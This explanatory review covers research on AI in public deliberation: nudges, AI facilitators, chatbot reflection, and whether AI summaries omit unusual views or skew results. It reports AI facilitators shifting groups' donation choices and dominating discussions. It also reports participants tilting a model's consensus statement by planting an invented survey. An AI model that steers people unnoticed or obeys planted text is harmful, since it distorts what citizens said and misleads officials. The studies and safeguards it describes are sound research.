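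As a check, eight research assistants rated 30 of the same statements. The researchers compared GPT-4's ratings, and those of one, two or three assistants at a time, with the average of the remaining assistants. GPT-4 came closer to that average than single assistants did on all four criteria, and closer than pairs on all except the use of examples, but groups of three came closer than GPT-4 on all four. The sample was small, and the assistants agreed with one another only weakly to moderately. GPT-4's main advantage was its cost, which was under four dollars for a 45-minute session.

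The platform had been skipping some nudges at random since 2022, so their effect could be tested experimentally. Participants asked to speak within 30 seconds after 10.4% of the 27,899 nudges, compared with 6.4% of the 5,222 skipped nudges. That is a relative increase of 65%, or about one extra request for every 25 nudges. The first nudge had the largest effect, with a response rate of around 15%. By the fourth, participants were no more likely to ask to speak than if the nudge had been skipped.

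GPT-4 rated the contributions that followed nudges about as highly as those that followed skipped nudges. The researchers concluded that nudges add ideas without lowering quality. But they had excluded statements of fewer than 100 characters, so a short reply to a nudge, such as "I agree with that", would not have affected the average.

By the end of 2025, more than 30,000 people had used the platform. Thirteen events that year had at least 100 participants. They included polls on waste management in Tunisia and on AI in public legal aid in Brazil, and in the largest, 3,028 people in the United States discussed civil rights and responsibilities. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault prevented the nudges from appearing, but the software still logged them as shown, which makes the logs from that year unreliable for studying nudges. The Nepalese trial took place during this period, so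 its participants presumably saw no nudges.

### Dynamic Deliberation

Another Stanford group, the Digital Economy Lab, uses a language model to summarise the discussion and look for agreement, which Stanford's automated moderator never does. The working paper *Beyond Moderation* describes the lab's method, "Dynamic Deliberation", in which participants discuss a topic online in several rounds. After each round, the model drafts consensus statements for them to vote on and suggests what to discuss next to refine or extend their agreement.

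In the bus example, the model might use the first round to draft the statement "The city should run later buses on the main routes". If most participants vote for it, the model could generate follow-up questions for the next round, such as which routes count as main ones or whether higher fares should pay for the service. Without such questions, online discussions often stay superficial or repeat the same points.

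In the lab's experiment, participants preferred AI-facilitated conversations and their outcomes, and those conversations were more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, said in The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) that AI facilitation could lead to "higher quality results in large group deliberations".

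The experiment tested the statements and the questions together, so it is hard to know which helped. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, separates the uses of AI more carefully. Their Finnish experiment from spring 2026, with about 400 students, independently varies whether participants use AI to learn about the topic and whether they use it to combine their viewpoints.

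The facilitator may also steer the group's opinion if it bases each round's questions on the agreement so far. Participants who reject the premise may then get little time to say so. Someone who thinks the city should spend the money on cycle lanes, for instance, has little to contribute to a discussion of which bus routes to extend.

Timing is another difficulty. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas et al., 2025), a survey of research on mostly written online discussions, cites evidence that unnecessary interventions can make a discussion more toxic, while failing to intervene may let a quarrel escalate. Even experienced human facilitators are not confident they can spot the right moment to intervene. Dynamic Deliberation partly avoids this problem because the model contributes between rounds.

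### deliberation.io in Washington, DC

Dynamic Deliberation is one component of deliberation.io, a free, open-source platform that the Digital Economy Lab developed with MIT's GOV/LAB. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues describe the platform in *DELIBERATION.IO* as a set of modules that an organiser can arrange without programming. One module shows users how everyone else's answers are distributed, another lets them vote on each other's comments, and a third asks them a series of questions to help them reflect on their opinions. The organiser can edit the prompts for the AI discussions.

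Washington, DC first used the platform in March 2025, for online and in-person discussions about AI in education. The city's technology office then used it on 15 July at a public listening session on how the government should use AI. According to the office, the main conclusion was that residents wanted AI to help them deal with the government, though people who attend such a session may be keener on AI in government than other residents. The team called the session a pilot and planned another for October. The session shows that a city is willing to try the platform, but we can learn little from it about whether the platform improves discussion.

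### Thinking it over with a chatbot first

An AI facilitator can also help before the discussion starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police.

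Before the chat, all participants read a short introduction to the policy and then spent seven minutes on one of three tasks. In 128 groups, they talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and not push anyone to change their mind. In 132 groups, participants answered similar questions in writing, without AI. In the remaining 131, they watched an unrelated video.

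To score the discussions, the researchers adapted the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists designed for parliamentary debates. Its seven parts include how well speakers justify their position, how they treat counterarguments, and whether they try to find common ground. A message like "I'm against it" scores low. One high-scoring participant accepted the advantages of facial recognition but argued that police could get the same benefits by searching footage after an incident, with a warrant. A language model scored every relevant message three times, and each group's score was the average across its messages.

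The groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and those that had reflected in writing (*d* = 0.27). Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much scores normally vary:

*d* = (average of one condition − average of the other) / standard deviation

A *d* of 0.31 is small to moderate. 61.8% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot made no difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. An organiser would therefore notice the benefit across hundreds of groups but probably not in any single group.

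The whole gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where *d* rose to 0.38. In the 88 one-sided groups, the chatbot made no detectable difference, although a sample that size could easily miss a small effect. Written reflection did not improve the discussions, and it left participants with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. This fits an older theory that people who reason alone mostly find arguments for what they already believe.

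Google's Gemma 4 both powered the chatbot and scored the discussions, so participants may have received higher scores for picking up the model's own way of structuring an argument. Li and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, checked the scores against those of a second Google model and human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement. That makes a serious error less likely, but a larger set of human ratings would be more convincing. It is also unclear whether the chatbot's questions helped or whether any conversation about the policy would have done as well.

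*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two experiments with 5,000 participants on deliberation.io, uses a better comparison for that purpose, because one alternative to its questioning chatbot was an AI that only corrected people's grammar. The questioning chatbot made extreme positions on a gun regulation related to mental health more moderate, so contact with an AI was not enough by itself to produce the effect. But this result is about people's opinions, which can become more moderate without being better reasoned.

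### Equal time, good arguments, agreement and satisfaction

One of these outcomes can improve without the others, even within a single study. Nudges led more people to ask for a turn but did not improve what they said. The chatbot in Li and colleagues' experiment improved the arguments, yet participants in all three conditions changed their opinions by about the same amount overall, though those who had used the chatbot changed theirs earlier. Before the discussion, chatbot users also reported understanding their opponents' reasons better, but the other participants had largely caught up by the end.

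The Stanford platform's queue limits the length of each turn but does not ensure equal speaking time, because a confident speaker can rejoin it as soon as the turn ends. The nudge experiment counted requests to speak rather than each person's share of the time, so it doesn't show whether speaking time was equal. Even equal time would not guarantee equal influence. At the webinar with Siu, the Taiwanese practitioner Yen-Ting Hsu objected that people with more cultural capital (the education and background that make public argument come easily) can make a persuasive point faster than others in the same 45 seconds. Siu accepted this and said that better language models might eventually help detect such gaps.

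Quality of argument is only part of a good discussion. Korre and colleagues list many other qualities that researchers try to measure, including turn-taking, politeness, empathy and diversity of views. They find that language models judge the structure of arguments about as well as people do, but have trouble with irony, humour and how engaged people are. A model can therefore assess whether participants gave reasons more reliably than whether they listened to one another.

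Agreement and satisfaction are easier to measure but harder to interpret. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the gap between a group's most extreme opinions narrowed during discussion by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale if participants had first used the chatbot, 0.45 if they had first reflected in writing and 0.37 if they had first watched the video. But a group can also converge on a mistake. Participants in Dynamic Deliberation may have preferred its consensus statements because the statements were better, or because people enjoy reaching agreement.

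## Whether AI summaries and facilitators distort what people say

A model can change the outcome of a deliberation at six points. In the bus consultation, it could word the question to be about routes rather than whether buses are worth the money. It could extract the shift worker's request for later buses but not her reason. It could group her request under "Timetables" or "Access to work", and different officials would read each group. It could leave out a point that only three people made. It could draft a statement of agreement, such as "Evening services should improve", that hides a dispute about fares. If it also runs the discussion, its prompts affect who speaks and what about.

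Human note-takers and moderators do all of this too. But the philosophers Lazar and Manuali point out in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) that different people have different biases, which partly cancel out over many consultations. A slant in one widely used model would recur in every consultation that used it.

### Do summaries leave out unusual views?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of what summaries miss, and it introduced a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models wrote 750 summaries from batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and rated from 1 to 5 how fully the summary captured it, which the researchers call representativeness.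 They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether it would suit policymakers, and compared it with a second summary.

These raters had not contributed comments to the summaries, so their ratings measure how well a summary covers opinions like theirs, not how faithfully it represents the people who did contribute.

The researchers looked for a model that could replace the human raters, so that they could score many more summaries than people could read. General-purpose models' correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4 on any of the four criteria, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. So the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 of the human judgements. On the other 900, its average correlation was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

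They used this trained judge to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The best, GPT-5-Mini, averaged 0.622 and the worst 0.550. Scores rose as the number of opinions in a batch increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger batches, but the first hundred people may also have already made most of the points. In either case, collecting more than about 100 comments is unlikely to produce a more representative summary.

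For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, the summaries represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08, slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. On an open question about how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Between randomly drawn groups, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

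People who think their view is unusual are often wrong about that. One of them wrote that it was too early to tell what tariffs would do, as many others had. So the researchers also used software to find opinions that really were unlike the rest, such as the view that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. The summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, although this group hardly overlapped with the people who thought their view was unusual. It seems that summaries can lose hesitant opinions as well as unusual ones.

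These gaps depend on the trained judge's scores, which agree only moderately with people's. If the judge gives low scores to vague or unusual opinions whatever the summary contains, the gaps are partly an artefact. The random groups do not rule that out. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### The same comments under different headings

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,260 public comments about an American rule on what shops must stock if they accept food stamps. The models were right at least 92% of the time about whether a commenter supported the rule. But when they had to name the main argument in their own words, all four chose the same theme for only 1.4% of the comments, and they produced three or four different themes for 78%.

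Some of this disagreement is about wording. The models labelled one convenience store worker's objection "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, twice, "small business impact". The first and last of these labels mean nearly the same thing, but an official who reads "inventory waste" will look for a different remedy from one who reads "small business impact".

When the researchers gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up, full agreement rose to 30%, but the models' choices still matched a human reader's only 41% to 70% of the time. Najera and colleagues argue that such a list hides disagreement rather than resolving it, because a comment that makes two arguments has to go into one category. An organiser can therefore infer little about how well a tool sorts people's reasons from how accurately it identifies who is for and who is against.

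In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used 42.3 million comments on American federal regulations to test how well language models predict what commenters say. They gave models a proposed rule and asked how it should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched what real commenters had written. Most models agreed more with government commenters than with any other group (up to 68% of those commenters' claims) and least with labour unions (as little as 26%). Asking a model to answer as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew.

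A model that is given the actual comments may not show the same slant when it summarises them, but the result counts against relying on simulated citizens where real ones are available. The models' points also lacked the evidence and personal experience that people supplied, and such details can matter. The final rule adopted some wording from 10.8% of the comments that the researchers linked to provisions the agency later modified, and from 26% of those linked to newly added provisions.

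*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether summaries lose arguments. The method maps the arguments around each proposal in a European Parliament debate and in its summary, then compares the two maps. This is promising because older automatic measures of accuracy often match human readers' judgments poorly, but the method is still only a proof of concept.

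### Steering by facilitators and by participants

The clearest evidence that an AI facilitator can steer a group comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three discussed by text chat for five minutes how to divide a real-money donation among three charities. In the main study, with 675 people, each group held one discussion without a facilitator, one with a model that summarised what people had said, and one with a model that stepped in when, for example, nobody was giving reasons.

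Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, although agreement was already so high without one that it had little room to rise. But the Global Fund for Women's share of the money was 5.5 percentage points lower with the more active facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one.

Based on the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the facilitators repeated one person's unusual proposal and so made it a starting point for everyone else. A human recapping a discussion might do the same, but the experiment had no human facilitators for comparison. The researchers also had not planned this analysis in advance. It involved 18 comparisons, one for each of nine charities under each of two facilitators, but chance alone is unlikely to explain these two differences (*p* < 0.001).

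Participants generally preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but messages were divided no more equally among the three members than in discussions without one. In a smaller study of 204 people, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three participants together wrote 100. A satisfaction survey would not have revealed the steering or the unequal participation.

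People can change their opinions without being steered. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot before group discussion, opinions moved by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale during the chatbot session, compared with 0.30 during written reflection and 0.24 during the unrelated video. They accept that this could reflect careful thought or undesirable influence from the chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a possible test by comparing how people's views change after talking to a model with how they changed in earlier Deliberative Polls. A match would be reassuring, but a model could push people in the same direction for worse reasons.

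Slanted summaries can influence people who took no part in the discussion. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than those who saw no summary. The study tested search pages rather than consultation reports, but an official who reads only a consultation's summary is in a similar position.

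*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that participants can also tilt a model's consensus statement, especially when opinion is evenly split, by planting text such as an invented survey in which 87% of the public support a policy, though defences reduce the effect.

### People who stay away

If mentioning AI changes who takes part, it can distort the result before a model processes any comments. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The descriptions assigned three of the tasks, chosen at random, to AI and the other three to people. When AI did the task, respondents were 0.30 points less willing to take part and rated the expected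 quality of the deliberation 0.29 points lower. These effects are small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations.

Respondents who saw large benefits and few risks in AI had little or no objection to its use in deliberation, so the average reluctance came from everyone else. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that this divide does not follow education or other familiar social differences. An organiser who balances a sample by age and education could therefore still recruit too many AI enthusiasts, and a better summary would not make up for the sceptics who stayed away.

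Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarise and organise arguments, which researchers tend to consider its most promising use. But they were reacting to a description, whereas participants in the charity experiment had tried AI facilitation and mostly liked it. People may dislike the idea more than the experience. This is little help to organisers, because people have to decide whether to accept an invitation before they have tried it.

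### Can summarising be kept apart from deciding?

Even a perfectly accurate model may be the wrong tool for some of this work. Lazar and Manuali assess uses of language models against six democratic values:

- equality
- authorisation, or citizens' control over those who act for them
- participation
- conciliation, which includes giving the losing side a reason to accept the result
- transformation, or changing one's views through contact with others
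- collective intelligence

They object to models that turn opinions into a collective result or predict how people would vote. They have no objection in principle to accurate summaries, which could serve all six values by helping governments take in more of what the public tells them.

People who lose a majority vote can check the count, which gives them a reason to accept the result. A minority has little reason to accept a consensus statement written by a language model, because nobody can inspect how the model got from the opinions to the text, and a second run may produce a different text.

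Even an accurate prediction of people's views does not let them participate in deliberation or change their minds through it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that drivers would reject higher parking charges to pay for night buses, but would change their minds after listening to a shift worker. The drivers would still not have listened to her or changed their minds.

Generative social choice is open to both objections. Its "trust, but verify" check largely answers the objection about conciliation, because the voters' own ratings determine whether the organisers adopt the slate. But people can approve a slate without talking to one another, so the check doesn't address the objection about transformation.

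Lazar and Manuali are less convincing on facilitation. They suspect that much of the benefit of deliberation depends on meeting in person. The Finnish experiment counts against this, because the format made little difference to how participants' opinions changed. However, the experiment did not test participants' willingness to compromise.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI can support every stage of a deliberation but should be kept out of formal decisions. They distinguish a model that finds agreement in what people have already said from one that generates the agreement itself. By this distinction, Remesh's bridging score would be safe, and a consensus statement written by a model would be risky.

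In practice, this distinction is hard to maintain. Enríquez and colleagues cite the Remesh policy trials as an example of discovery, but in those trials GPT-4 wrote the policy clauses. Dynamic Deliberation, part of the platform that Enríquez and Pei helped build, also uses a model to draft the statements that participants vote on.

Summaries can also influence decisions, because a model has to leave something out and a mayor who reads only the summary cannot act on a point that is missing from it. Summarising is separate from deciding only if the mayor can check the original comments and has time to do so. She can do this with three hundred comments, but with thirty thousand she depends on the summary, as she would on a civil servant's digest. She can hold the civil servant responsible for what the digest leaves out, however, which she cannot do with a model.

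### Which safeguards work against which distortions

| Safeguard | Most useful against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Links to original quotations | Points the model has misreported | Points it has left out |
| Correction by participants | Misreported or missing points, and agreement that nobody reached | Steering that participants do not notice |
| Published questions and prompts | Leading questions and slanted instructions | Slant in the model itself |
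| Comparison of several models | Arbitrary grouping | Errors the models have in common |

Quotation links like those in Talk to the City don't help readers find omissions, because an omitted comment has no link. Listing all the comments that produced no claim would be an easy improvement. The list would not include the shift worker's comment, though, because the model kept her request and left out only the reason for it.

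A participant who saw the model's version of her comment would notice what it had left out. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, proposes that organisers show participants how the system categorised their input and let them flag errors. This is the best of the four safeguards against omission, but it takes time, and the people who come back to check may be those with the strongest views.

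Participants' criticism can also lead an AI to overcorrect its drafts. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the Habermas Machine's first drafts gave majority and minority opinions fair weight. After participants criticised the drafts, the revised statements won more approval but tended to give minority views too much weight. A final vote by all participants would show whether a revised statement still has broad support, but not whether it gives minority views fair weight.

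When a project publishes its prompts, outsiders can check them for leading instructions and rerun the analysis. But the four models in the food stamp study grouped the comments differently even though they were given identically worded prompts, so a prompt explains only part of the result. Publishing prompts may also make it easier for people to insert text that the model will treat as instructions.

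Najera and colleagues recommend that organisers keep every model's reading and have people review the comments on which the models differ. When the models chose their own themes, people would have had to review nearly all the comments. With the experts' list of themes, the models split three or four ways on only 12%. But agreement between models doesn't prove that they are accurate. The DeliberationBank researchers found that, on tariffs and on AI, every model they tested was worse at representing people who thought their own view was unusual than at representing everyone else.

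Probably none of the four safeguards would have revealed the shift in the charity donations. Parisi and colleagues found it because they also ran discussions without a facilitator. An organiser with many discussion rooms could do the same by leaving a few randomly chosen rooms without AI, much as the Stanford platform skipped some of its nudges.

AI summaries also need to be compared with human ones. Weinberg would bar any tool from public deliberations unless independent tests show that it preserves rare and dissenting views about as well as human summarisers do. Models wrote all the summaries in DeliberationBank, so it cannot show whether a civil servant would have represented the unusual views any better.
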